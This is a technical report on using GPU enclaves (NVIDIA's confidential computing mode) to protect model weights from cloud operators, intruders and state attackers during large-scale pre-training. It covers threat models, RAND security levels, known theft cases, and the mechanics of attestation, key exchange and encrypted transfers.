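# Protecting model weights with GPU enclaves during the training of foundation models

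## What a developer exposes when it trains on someone else's machines

GPU enclaves are a hardware protection for AI models trained on rented computers. A large model consists of its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid for the training. The company that trains the model (the developer) often rents its machines from a cloud or data-centre company (the operator). On ordinary machines, the operator's administrators and software can read the weights in memory. This exposure lasts longest during pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, when the model learns from a very large body of data for weeks or months. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of the computer that the hardware blocks even the machine's own administrators from accessing. Central processors (CPUs) had enclaves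 first, and NVIDIA added them to its graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in AI training, with its Hopper generation.

A developer that rents a server relies on hardware and software that the operator controls. The operator owns the building and the network switches, and its staff can open a server, remove a GPU or attach a device to a cable. Staff can also restart a server and replace its firmware remotely through the management controller, a small separate computer on the server's board. Firmware is the built-in code that runs before any operating system starts, and a GPU has its own. Above the firmware runs the hypervisor, the operator's software that divides one physical server among several virtual machines.

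*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's enclaves, assumes an attacker who may control any layer inside the server and can also rewrite a GPU's firmware or move the GPU between customers' virtual machines. Even a developer that trusts the operator could face such an attacker, because an outsider who breaks into the hypervisor gains the hypervisor's powers. Renting whole servers without a hypervisor removes only that layer.

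### One training step

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training run at the relevant scale. Kimi K2 is a Chinese model with 1.04 trillion parameters (here, a parameter is one weight). Its developer later published the weights, so they are no longer secret, but the hardware layout is typical enough to serve as an example. Each server had eight NVIDIA GPUs and 2 TB of ordinary memory. NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct link, joined the GPUs inside a server, and eight network connections of 400 gigabits per second joined each server to the others. No single GPU can hold a model of this size. One copy of the weights, together with the buffer for the gradients described below, took about 6 TB, spread over 256 GPUs in 32 servers.

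Training repeats one loop, and Kimi K2's training took roughly 230,000 rounds of 67 million tokens (word fragments) each. In each round, a batch of text travels from storage over the network into a server's main memory. The processor prepares the text and passes it to the GPUs over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-in devices. The weights take the same route when a job resumes after a crash. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) points out that with an ordinary GPU, an untrusted hypervisor can leak whatever crosses between the processor and the GPU.

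The GPUs then run the forward pass, in which each layer combines its input with its weights. The software compares the model's predictions with the real text and computes the loss, a single number for how wrong they were. In the backward pass, the GPUs go back through the layers and compute the gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little. Weights, gradients and intermediate results (activations) are stored unencrypted in GPU memory. Gu and colleagues describe how, outside the protected mode, administrators on the host can freely read and change that memory through address windows that the GPU opens on the PCIe connection. Kimi K2's training software also moved activations to main memory, and on smaller clusters it could move part of the optimizer's data there too. The hypervisor can read data in main memory without accessing the GPU.

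An intruder with access to memory could copy the weights and the optimizer's data while training is running, because neither changes during the forward and backward passes. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) uses this interval to save them while the GPUs continue computing. A copy made during the interval would come from a single training step instead of mixing data from two.

Different groups of GPUs have now seen different text, so they must combine their gradients through collective operations, in which many GPUs share or add up numbers. The best known, all-reduce, sums the gradients and gives every participant the total. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) models each device in the usual ring of N devices as sending 2(N−1)/N times the size of its data. For a trillion gradients at 2 bytes each, that approaches 4 TB of outgoing traffic per step for every copy of the model.

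Many training runs, including Kimi K2's, divide the optimizer's data among the GPUs to save memory. Each GPU then updates only its own share of the weights and sends the new values to the others. The links between GPUs therefore carry the weights as well as gradients at every step, and where those links run through the operator's switches, the operator can record the weights.

The optimizer computes the weight updates. Adam, the standard choice for years, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient g and a running average v of the gradient's square.

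m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

weight ← weight − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ are constants slightly below one, η is the learning rate (the step size), and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The full version also corrects m and v for having started at zero. A weight whose gradients point steadily one way moves faster than one whose gradients fluctuate. The two averages and a more precise copy of the weights make up the optimizer state, which normally sits in GPU memory with everything else and is just as readable.

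At intervals the training software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and optimizer state from which the job can resume after an interruption. Checkpoints have to be frequent. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, more than eight times a day. The system it describes uses each server's main memory and a neighbouring server's to hold compressed records of recent changes, and sends full copies to remote storage less often. Such a scheme leaves pieces of the model in main memory and a complete copy in storage. If the stored checkpoint is unencrypted, it is a more convenient target for a thief than the live model, which would have to be collected in pieces from the GPU memory of dozens of servers.

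### Two terabytes or fourteen

How much there is to steal depends on what the thief wants. The figures below are for a one-trillion-parameter model trained with Adam in mixed precision, which uses 16-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic and 32-bit numbers where more accuracy is needed.

| What the GPUs keep | Bytes per parameter | Total | Saved in a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB | yes |
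| Precise copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB | yes |
| Running average m, 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB | yes |
| Running average v, 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB | yes |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB | no |

The saved rows take up 14 bytes per parameter, the count that Han and colleagues use, or 14 TB for a model with a trillion parameters. Gradients bring the total in memory to 16 bytes per parameter, a count that goes back to *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced dividing optimizer state among GPUs.

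The weights appear twice, once for speed and once for accuracy. GPUs multiply 16-bit numbers much faster than 32-bit ones, and 16-bit numbers take half the memory. But a 16-bit number holds only about three significant digits, so if the optimizer adds a change one ten-thousandth the size of the weight, the change is lost to rounding. The training software therefore adds these small changes to the 32-bit copy, then rounds it to 16 bits for the next forward pass. The checkpoint also includes the averages m and v because a job that resumes without them can produce large spikes or noisy updates, according to *LLMTailor* (2026).

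The figure of 14 is conventional and can vary with the optimizer. *M+Adam* (2026) lists a version of Adam that keeps m and v in 16 bits and needs 8 bytes per parameter for its precise weights and averages together. Muon, the optimizer in the Kimi K2 run, keeps only one running average, as *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) notes in describing a similar method. The 2 TB figure for the weights is firmer, but it grows with the model. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which comes to 5.6 TB at 2 bytes each.

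Running the model requires only the 2 TB, and the other 12 TB are useful for continuing the training where the developer left off. Both amounts are small for a data center. One of the 400-gigabit connections in Kimi K2's servers could in principle carry 2 TB in 40 seconds and the full checkpoint in under five minutes, though a connection to the outside world would probably be slower.

### Why encrypting disks and networks is not enough

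Security engineers distinguish between data at rest (stored on a disk), data in transit (moving over a network) and data in use (held in memory while a program works on it). Encryption protects data at rest and in transit well, with little overhead. Disk encryption keeps a thief from reading a stolen drive, and Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites, keeps an eavesdropper from reading traffic on a tapped cable.

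Both protections stop working once computation starts. To resume from an encrypted checkpoint, a server has to decrypt the weights into main memory. The disk key is usually there too, so an operator who can read that memory gets both the weights and the key to every other checkpoint encrypted with it. The GPU adds no protection, because code and data must be unencrypted in its memory before it can process them. Pre-training exposes the whole model in this way for as long as the run lasts, whereas a web server may expose one customer record for a few milliseconds.

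Cryptographers have ways to compute on data that stays protected. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply numbers without decrypting them. Multi-party computation splits every number into random-looking shares held by separate computers, which compute on the shares by exchanging messages and must not collude. Both methods are far too slow for training foundation models. In *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, Mihara (2026) trained a network of fewer than 7,000 weights while keeping the data, weights, gradients and optimizer state encrypted throughout, and ten passes over 4,800 small images took 2,967 seconds.

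Larger demonstrations are faster because they protect less. In *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a multi-party system took about 60 seconds and 26 GB of traffic per party for one fine-tuning step on 32 short sentences, using a small language model whose base weights were public. At that rate, about nine tokens a second, processing Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens would take more than 50,000 years. A thousand such pairs of machines would still take about half a century, and the model would be thousands of times smaller than Kimi K2. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 650 seconds for a batch of 16 under homomorphic encryption, but the server reads the base weights in the clear. Its method hides a customer's data from the model's owner, whereas a developer training on someone else's machines needs to hide the model from the server's owner.

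### What an enclave is

An enclave instead decrypts the data, computes on it at close to the usual speed, and relies on the chip to keep everyone else out. The developer then has to trust the chip's maker and design rather than the operator, which is a real concession.

The processor's part of the protection is a confidential virtual machine, which behaves like any rented virtual machine except that the processor encrypts its memory with a key the hypervisor never has. An administrator who reads that memory from the host sees only ciphertext. Intel sells this feature as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. The GPU has a setting called CC mode (for confidential computing), which blocks the host from reading the GPU's protected memory and encrypts what the GPU exchanges with the confidential virtual machine. Dedicated security processors inside the GPU enforce this. Gu and colleagues stress that NVIDIA's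 version cannot work alone, because the program that directs the GPU runs on the processor, and an attacker who controlled that program would control the GPU too. Even with both protections, the operator can still stop the job by switching the machines off.

The operator controls the path between the two protected areas, so data crosses it under authenticated encryption. Encryption alone does not always reveal tampering. With some ciphers, an attacker who flips a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted message, even without being able to read it. Authenticated encryption adds a tag, a short code that the sender computes from the ciphertext and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the tag and discards the message if the two differ. The most common such scheme, AES-GCM, uses the standard cipher, AES, in a mode called GCM that produces the tag along with the ciphertext. Each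 message also needs a number that must never repeat under the same key. NVIDIA's GPUs increase this number with each message, so if an attacker resends a recorded message, the tags no longer match.

The developer cannot see the machine, so an operator could set up an ordinary virtual machine and label it confidential to obtain the weights. Attestation lets the developer check what is running before it releases them. The chip produces a report that lists the hardware, the firmware and the software it has started, and signs it with a key that traces back to a secret the manufacturer built into the silicon. The developer checks the signature and compares the list with what it expects, and only then gives the machine the key that decrypts the weights.

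## Who might steal weights during training, and the security case for hiding them

The most obvious thief is someone who works for the operator, such as an administrator who already has the passwords or a data center technician who already has a badge. An administrator might look into a customer's memory out of curiosity, or copy the contents because of a bribe or a threat. RAND (2024), an American research organization, interviewed 32 experts for its study *Securing AI Model Weights* and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, including bribery, extortion and placing an agent in a job at the target.

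An outsider can reach the same position by taking over the operator's systems. Criminals might want weights to sell, and a foreign intelligence service might want them for its own country's companies or agencies. A single break-in may expose several customers.

A government may not need to break in if it can order the data center's operator to hand over the weights. RAND mostly assumes in its estimates that the attackers are foreign spies working in secret, but it warns that protecting weights is much harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. A developer that rents a data center abroad therefore has to consider the host country's government as well as its hackers.

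An insider at the developer, such as an engineer on the training team, can often read the weights with the developer's permission. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Enclaves do little against an attacker who already has the developer's keys.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND ranked attackers by resources and skill, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which of them a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

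| Level | Attackers it should stop | One measure for the weights | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Encrypt stored weights where practical | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Keep weights only on servers, never on local devices | – |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Give staff access only through software that makes copying hard | 2 |
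| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run over 100 a year | Use confidential computing while the weights are in use | 4 |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Cut stored weights off from every outside network | 8 |

These levels rest on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale, where some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone and others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state. In its press release for the study, RAND (2024) estimates that an amateur has less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the machine-learning software of a company with only SL1 defenses, while the best-resourced state has more than an 80 percent chance.

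When a developer rents machines, the operator's security limits how well the weights can be protected. A developer with SL4 offices and an SL2 data center has roughly SL2 security for the weights stored there. The SL3 measures already include using suppliers whose security matches the developer's own. The level that covers a bribed administrator depends on who is paying. SL3 covers an administrator working for a criminal group, but one working for a state may also have the state's tools.

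The leading developers are not yet near SL4. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026 that security assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had acknowledged in its August risk report that its security could not counter sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, and had maintained that no leading developer had reached the required level.

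In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe the most capable class of attacker. They wrote the standard for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and use access that a state has built up over decades. Spending that much makes sense only if the weights are extraordinarily valuable. They mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose best model may be worth more for use in its own laboratories than for sale to customers.

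Their design keeps the weights in Weight Enclaves, which, despite the name, are isolated parts of a network, each inside a single building. It combines hardware protection in the GPU with shielded racks, vetted staff, signed software and a network with no outside connection. Few ordinary cloud data centers could meet these requirements. Nevo goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top-priority state operation. Renting standard cloud machines with enclaves switched on is better understood as a step toward SL4.

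### Thefts on the public record

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a cloud operator, or an intruder in its systems, stealing a frontier model's weights. The closest report is second-hand. TIME's *Exclusive Report*, from April 2025, covers a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Officials and data-center operators told Gladstone about an attack on a top American technology company's AI data center in which the attackers stole intellectual property. The article identifies neither the company nor the property.

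Weights have leaked in other ways. RAND counts one leak of a leading model, a language model from Meta in March 2023, and arguably a second, from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both apparently leaked after the developer gave copies to outsiders. Intruders have also gained access to AI companies' systems without taking weights, as far as anyone has said. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and an unauthorized group that reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access meant for a contractor.

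In the best-documented insider theft, Google software engineer Linwei Ding took trade secrets about AI infrastructure. Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on its supercomputing data centers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its GPU systems, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one training machine. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's badge to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting his own start-up.

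A grand jury first indicted Ding in 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft (US Department of Justice, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*). The charges later grew, and on January 29, 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (quoted in Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction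 (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

In a second case, still in its early stages, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. He is charged with intercepting oral communications or attempting to, which carries up to five years in prison. Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, reported no plea and no allegation that a foreign government had directed him. OpenAI said it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed weights (The Times of Israel, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room*, 2026).

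The absence of a known cloud case is weak evidence of safety. Many of RAND's national-security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. An administrator who reads memory through the hypervisor also leaves no trace on the developer's side. The absence is probably stronger evidence about ordinary employees acting for money, who are more likely to leave a trail, as Ding did.

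### The case for enclaves

The security case has five premises:

1. A model's weights hold most of its value.
2. Pre-training keeps them readable in memory for weeks or months.
3. The operator, or whoever controls its systems, can reach that memory.
4. Contracts and access logs cannot prevent a copy.
5. An enclave closes this path at a price the developer can bear.

RAND attributes the value of weights to the data, research and training that go into them. Training alone reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024.

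Training methods may be worth as much as the weights, because a better method improves every model a rival builds afterwards, while stolen weights give the rival only one. Thiergart points out that such a secret can be a few lines of code, which makes it much harder to guard than terabytes of weights. This objection is right about the value of training methods, but it barely weakens the case for hiding weights, which requires only that the weights be worth stealing. An enclave also hides the training code, which runs in the same encrypted memory, but it cannot hide what engineers remember or discuss in meetings.

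A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by training its own model on the other model's answers. This is called distillation. In September 2026, American agencies warned that six Chinese firms had distilled models including Claude and GPT on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation reduces the reward for stealing weights, but it requires a model that the rival can query, which rules out models that are still in pre-training or that the developer keeps for internal use.

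### Half-trained models and base models

Weights copied early in a run are worth much less than the finished set. A thief who takes a checkpoint halfway through still has to supply the other half of the computing, along with suitable data and a large enough cluster. Only another large developer or a state could do that. But an intruder with lasting access can wait, and a copy from the last day of pre-training is nearly as good as the final one.

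Some months of exposure are therefore more dangerous than others. A developer could in principle start training unprotected and later resume from a checkpoint inside enclaves, paying for protection only once the weights have become valuable. But a well-equipped thief could copy the unprotected checkpoint and finish the training alone.

At the end of pre-training, the developer has a base model, which continues text and has had little or no safety training. The developer later trains it to refuse dangerous requests, and adds filters and monitoring when customers start to use it. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) notes that someone who steals a finished model can run it without the filters and monitoring. According to Thiergart, the thief can also strip out the safety training. A thief who takes the base model would have little or no safety training to remove.

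The difference in danger is probably modest, because anyone able to run a trillion-parameter model should also be able to remove its safety training. A base model is also awkward to use, because it has not learned to follow instructions or carry out long tasks, and the thief has to provide that training. A rival laboratory does such work routinely and might even prefer a model that nobody else has fine-tuned, but a criminal group would find it a serious obstacle.

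### Easier targets than live memory

A practical thief would look for the least protected copy of the weights, which may be a stored checkpoint rather than the memory of a training cluster. Once the model goes on sale, the developer copies the weights to inference servers, which run the model for customers and have to stay connected to the internet. In May 2025 Thiergart mentioned that some companies still kept weights on researchers' own laptops. RAND warns that an attacker can steal the weights through one less secure copy even if security is comprehensive everywhere else.

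This objection is the most damaging one for a developer that would buy enclaves and change nothing else, because training in enclaves achieves little if the developer then serves the model from ordinary machines. But it is a reason to protect storage and inference first. Encryption can protect stored checkpoints if the operator cannot get the key, and enclaves are available for inference too. Once a developer has protected both, the training cluster is where the operator can still read the model. The model also first exists there, possibly months before any inference server holds a copy.

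### The operator's good name

A cloud company that stole from a customer would risk losing all its other customers. That risk is a strong reason to doubt that a large operator would order such a theft. It is a much weaker reason to trust every administrator, who may gain personally while the company bears the damage, and it does not deter intruders. A government order can also override this deterrent.

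Reputation also works only when the victim finds out about the theft. The operator keeps the records of who logged in to the host, and an intruder with enough control can alter them. Even accurate logs reveal a copy only after someone has made it, and no court can guarantee that the thief's copy is deleted. Ding's uploads went on for about a year at a company with far more security staff than most. BakerHostetler's *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the case, explains that he used routine credentials and approved tools, which is why such conduct can go unnoticed for months. Contracts and logs probably deter some people, but they hardly matter when the buyer can protect the thief from prosecution.

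### Moving terabytes unnoticed

RAND counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, since transferring terabytes is easier to spot or block than transferring a few documents. A thief can make the transfer harder to notice by sending the weights slowly. At 10 megabits per second, one forty-thousandth of the capacity of a single 400-gigabit connection, sending the 2 TB of weights in a trillion-parameter model would take about 18 and a half days. Rounding each weight to 4 bits would cut that to under five days but somewhat reduce the model's quality. The thief could send the weights from a checkpoint, which stays fixed while training changes the live weights.

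The defense also depends on who monitors the network. On rented machines, the operator does most of the monitoring, so an attacker who controls the operator's systems may also control the alarms. A technician could bypass the network by carrying the weights out on a disk. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether strict limits on outgoing data are worthwhile. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on data leaving any system that holds the weights, which would make a slow theft take far longer.

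### Whether enclaves are the right remedy

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights. In mid-2024 the study still described the technology as at an early stage and not ready for production, although the press release listed it among the measures developers could put in place within a year.

Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, also depend on the processor's enclave, and that manufacturers still exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to withstand. An enclave that works as designed should therefore stop an administrator who reads memory through the host's software, or an intruder who controls the hypervisor. It gives much less assurance against a bribed technician with tools and time. A government could no longer get the weights by ordering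 the operator to copy memory, but it could order physical access to the machines, or pressure the chip's maker if it has power over that company.

Whether the overhead of enclaves is acceptable depends partly on the alternatives. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would require tens of billions of dollars, and suggests starting with small pilot sites that run finished models and do no pre-training. Developers have also begun to accept delays for security. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli report on the Financial Times story. By comparison, an enclave that made a 100-day training run 10 percent longer would add ten days.

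## How a GPU enclave is built and closed to the host

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how CC mode works inside its chips. The most detailed public account is a reconstruction by Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University. They studied an H100, a data-center GPU of the Hopper generation, by adding logging to the drivers whose source code NVIDIA publishes, intercepting calls from the other drivers, and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. Their server had eight H100s, but its setup allowed only one per confidential virtual machine, so the findings cover a single GPU. They ran small test programs rather than a training job, but the same mechanisms should apply in training because CC mode protects memory and transfers regardless of what the program computes.

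### Why the GPU needs a confidential virtual machine

The GPU's driver is the program that reserves GPU memory, copies data into it and sends the GPU commands. In CC mode the driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine, which also holds the keys that encrypt the weights on their way to the GPU, and the weights themselves before they are sent. An attacker who broke into the virtual machine could tell the driver to copy the weights back from the GPU and decrypt them with those keys.

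The virtual machine cannot protect the GPU's copy of the weights either. The processor blocks devices from the virtual machine's private memory because the host controls the devices. This matters little for a disk or network card, which only stores or carries data, so software in the virtual machine can encrypt the data first without sharing the key. But a GPU has to compute on the weights in plaintext, so it needs its own protected memory and a way to agree with the virtual machine on keys that the host cannot learn.

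*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) requires a processor that supports Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. On AMD machines, it recommends the stronger SEV-SNP, because that version also guards against a host that tampers with the virtual machine's memory. The host then assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine.

NVIDIA's documentation now also describes an arrangement for AI laboratories that run dedicated servers. The laboratory controls all the software on the host, and the owner of the infrastructure is outside the trust boundary. The servers don't run an operator's hypervisor, so the laboratory doesn't need a virtual machine to guard against one, but it has to trust its own host software and administrators.

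### The security engines and the protected region

The H100 spreads the work of CC mode over several small processors and hardware units, which NVIDIA calls engines.

| Engine | Main jobs in CC mode |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Checks the signature on the next processor's firmware and starts it |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Agrees on keys with the driver and manages the GPU |
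| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Sets up protected memory, signs attestation reports, checks signed commands, erases memory |
| Copy engines | Move data in and out of protected memory, with hardware for encryption and decryption |

This division of labor is partly inferred. According to an NVIDIA talk, the FSP handles the setup of CC mode and attestation, but according to the company's patents, SEC2 handles both. Gu and colleagues could not determine from outside the chip which engine does, but they point out that the answer doesn't affect security because a developer has to trust both engines anyway.

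The engines guard a part of GPU memory called the compute protected region, which takes up most of the memory and holds the weights during training. The hardware keeps the host out of this region and also restricts what the GPU's own units can do with its contents. Once a compute engine has accessed the region, any attempt to access memory outside it causes a fault. Only the copy engines, among those that ordinary programs can use, can move data out of the region, and their hardware encrypts the data as it leaves. The GSP can also send data out at the driver's request, after encrypting it. A programming error in a training job therefore cannot leak plaintext weights into memory that the host can read.

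The idea came from video playback. Earlier NVIDIA chips kept decoded films in a similar region, and other parts of the GPU could not copy the frames out of it.

### Starting the chip

An administrator turns on CC mode by changing a setting in a small memory chip attached to the GPU. The change takes effect at the next reset, which also wipes the GPU's memory. The operator may well make this change, and the developer later checks the result through attestation.

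The GPU then boots in a fixed order, and each stage checks the next before starting it. The FSP starts from code that NVIDIA built permanently into the chip. On some boards, a separate security controller also checks the FSP's firmware.

The GSP comes next. Its firmware comes with the driver, so NVIDIA can update it without changing the chip. The driver puts the firmware in unprotected main memory and sends the FSP its address, hash (a short fingerprint of the code) and signature. The FSP copies the first part into the GPU and verifies it there, so the host cannot swap the code after the check. The verified code then loads and checks the larger program that manages the GPU.

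Signatures prevent the operator from installing its own firmware, but the operator could still install old, flawed versions that NVIDIA had signed. To block those versions, NVIDIA added firmware revocation in the GPU generations before Hopper. Hopper added a root of trust on the chip and a boot process that records what it loads, which attestation depends on.

### Agreeing on keys in front of the host

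The driver and the GPU must now establish a shared secret over their only connection, which the host controls. They do this with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted sessions. The driver opens the session, and the GSP responds.

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the central step as a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In the textbook version, both sides know a large prime p and a base g. The driver picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p (the remainder after dividing gᵃ by p). The GPU picks a secret b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each side raises the number it received to its own secret power, and both arrive at the same result:

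(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ (mod p)

The host sees gᵃ and gᵇ, but computing gᵃᵇ from them is impractical if p is large enough. Modern systems usually replace these powers with elliptic-curve operations, which provide the same security with shorter numbers.

The key exchange alone would not stop a host from impersonating the GPU to the driver and the driver to the GPU, and agreeing on a separate secret with each. SPDM therefore also lets the driver authenticate the GPU. This authentication ultimately depends on a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host.

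From the shared secret, the two sides derive 44 separate keys:

| Engine | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Management commands and replies | 2 |
| GSP | Memory transfers between the driver and the GSP | 2 |
| GSP | Reports of memory faults | 2 |
| SEC2 | Commands and data sent to SEC2 | 4 |
| SEC2 | Orders to erase memory | 2 |
| Copy engines | Bulk data, such as weights and training text | 32 |

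Most of the keys belong to the H100's eight copy engines. Each engine has one pair of keys for ordinary programs and another for kernel drivers, and each pair has separate keys for incoming and outgoing data. An attacker who obtained one key could therefore read only one kind of traffic in one direction.

The keys last only until the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets, and the reset wipes the GPU's memory before the host can access it again. During normal operation, the driver also sends signed commands telling SEC2 to erase memory that a program has freed.

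### What the firewall leaves visible

The GPU normally lets the host reach its registers and its memory through separate address windows. The registers are small storage locations that control the chip and show its state. When the GPU boots in CC mode, a firewall blocks the host's access to the protected region of GPU memory and hides most of the registers.

To measure how much the firewall hides, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that simulates a hostile administrator. It read the whole 16 MB register window of an H100 in 4-byte steps, once with CC mode off and once with it on, making about 4.2 million reads per pass.

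| What a read returned | CC mode off | CC mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A nonzero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The figure of 99.78 percent slightly overstates the firewall's effect, because most of those addresses returned only an error with CC mode off. It is fairer to compare the number of fields that returned a value in each mode. This fell from about 333,000 with CC mode off to 1,042 with it on, a roughly 320-fold reduction, which is still large. The zeros also make it hard for an attacker to tell a hidden register from an address with nothing behind it.

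Nobody outside NVIDIA can say whether the remaining 1,042 fields are harmless, because the company has not published what most of its registers do. Exposing one sensitive register could matter more than exposing a thousand harmless ones. Some fields had to stay exposed because the operator needs some access to manage the card. One register that the host can still read reveals only when the GPU has logged a new memory fault, which is rare. The scan tested only reading, so it could not show which registers the host can still change. Gu and colleagues want NVIDIA to document the exposed fields and explain why each is necessary.

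CC mode also restricts the operator's other ways into a server. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the management controller can still see general information about the card's health but cannot access customer data. CC mode also disables the JTAG port, which engineers use to debug chips, and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. A development mode turns the counters back on so that programmers can tune their code. A GPU in that mode fails attestation, so an operator should not be able to pass it off as fully protected.

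In full CC mode, the driver by default accepts no work until the attestation software or the user marks the GPU as ready.

### One block of weights on its way in

Suppose a training job resumes from a checkpoint. The software has fetched a block of weights and decrypted it in the virtual machine's private memory, which the GPU cannot read. The virtual machine therefore sets aside some ordinary memory that both the host and the GPU can access, called a staging buffer or bounce buffer. The block then moves in four steps:

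1. **Encrypt.** The driver encrypts the block with AES-GCM, using the copy engine's key for incoming data, and computes the tag that reveals tampering.
2. **Copy.** The driver writes the ciphertext and the tag to the staging buffer. The copy engine fetches both over PCIe.
3. **Verify.** The copy engine recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key. If the two tags differ, the transfer fails.
4. **Decrypt.** The copy engine turns the ciphertext back into weights and stores them in the protected region.

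An administrator who reads the staging buffer gets ciphertext, and so does a technician who records the signals on the PCIe connection. Both can still see that a transfer took place and roughly how large it was.

The evidence for this route is good but indirect. Weights travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, and its main driver is closed-source. Gu and colleagues saw that driver collect the copy engines' keys and call a standard encryption library, but they could not follow the block. They describe their account of its path as a reasoned guess and list the security of CUDA transfers as unknown. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the same route through the staging buffer, so the main uncertainty is whether NVIDIA implemented it correctly.

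Batches of training text enter the GPU in the same way. A checkpoint leaves by the reverse route. The copy engine encrypts it with the key for outgoing data, and the driver verifies and decrypts it in the virtual machine's private memory. CC mode doesn't protect the checkpoint beyond that point, so the training software has to encrypt it again with a key the developer controls before writing it to the operator's storage. The GPU's session keys wouldn't work for this because they are lost when the session ends.

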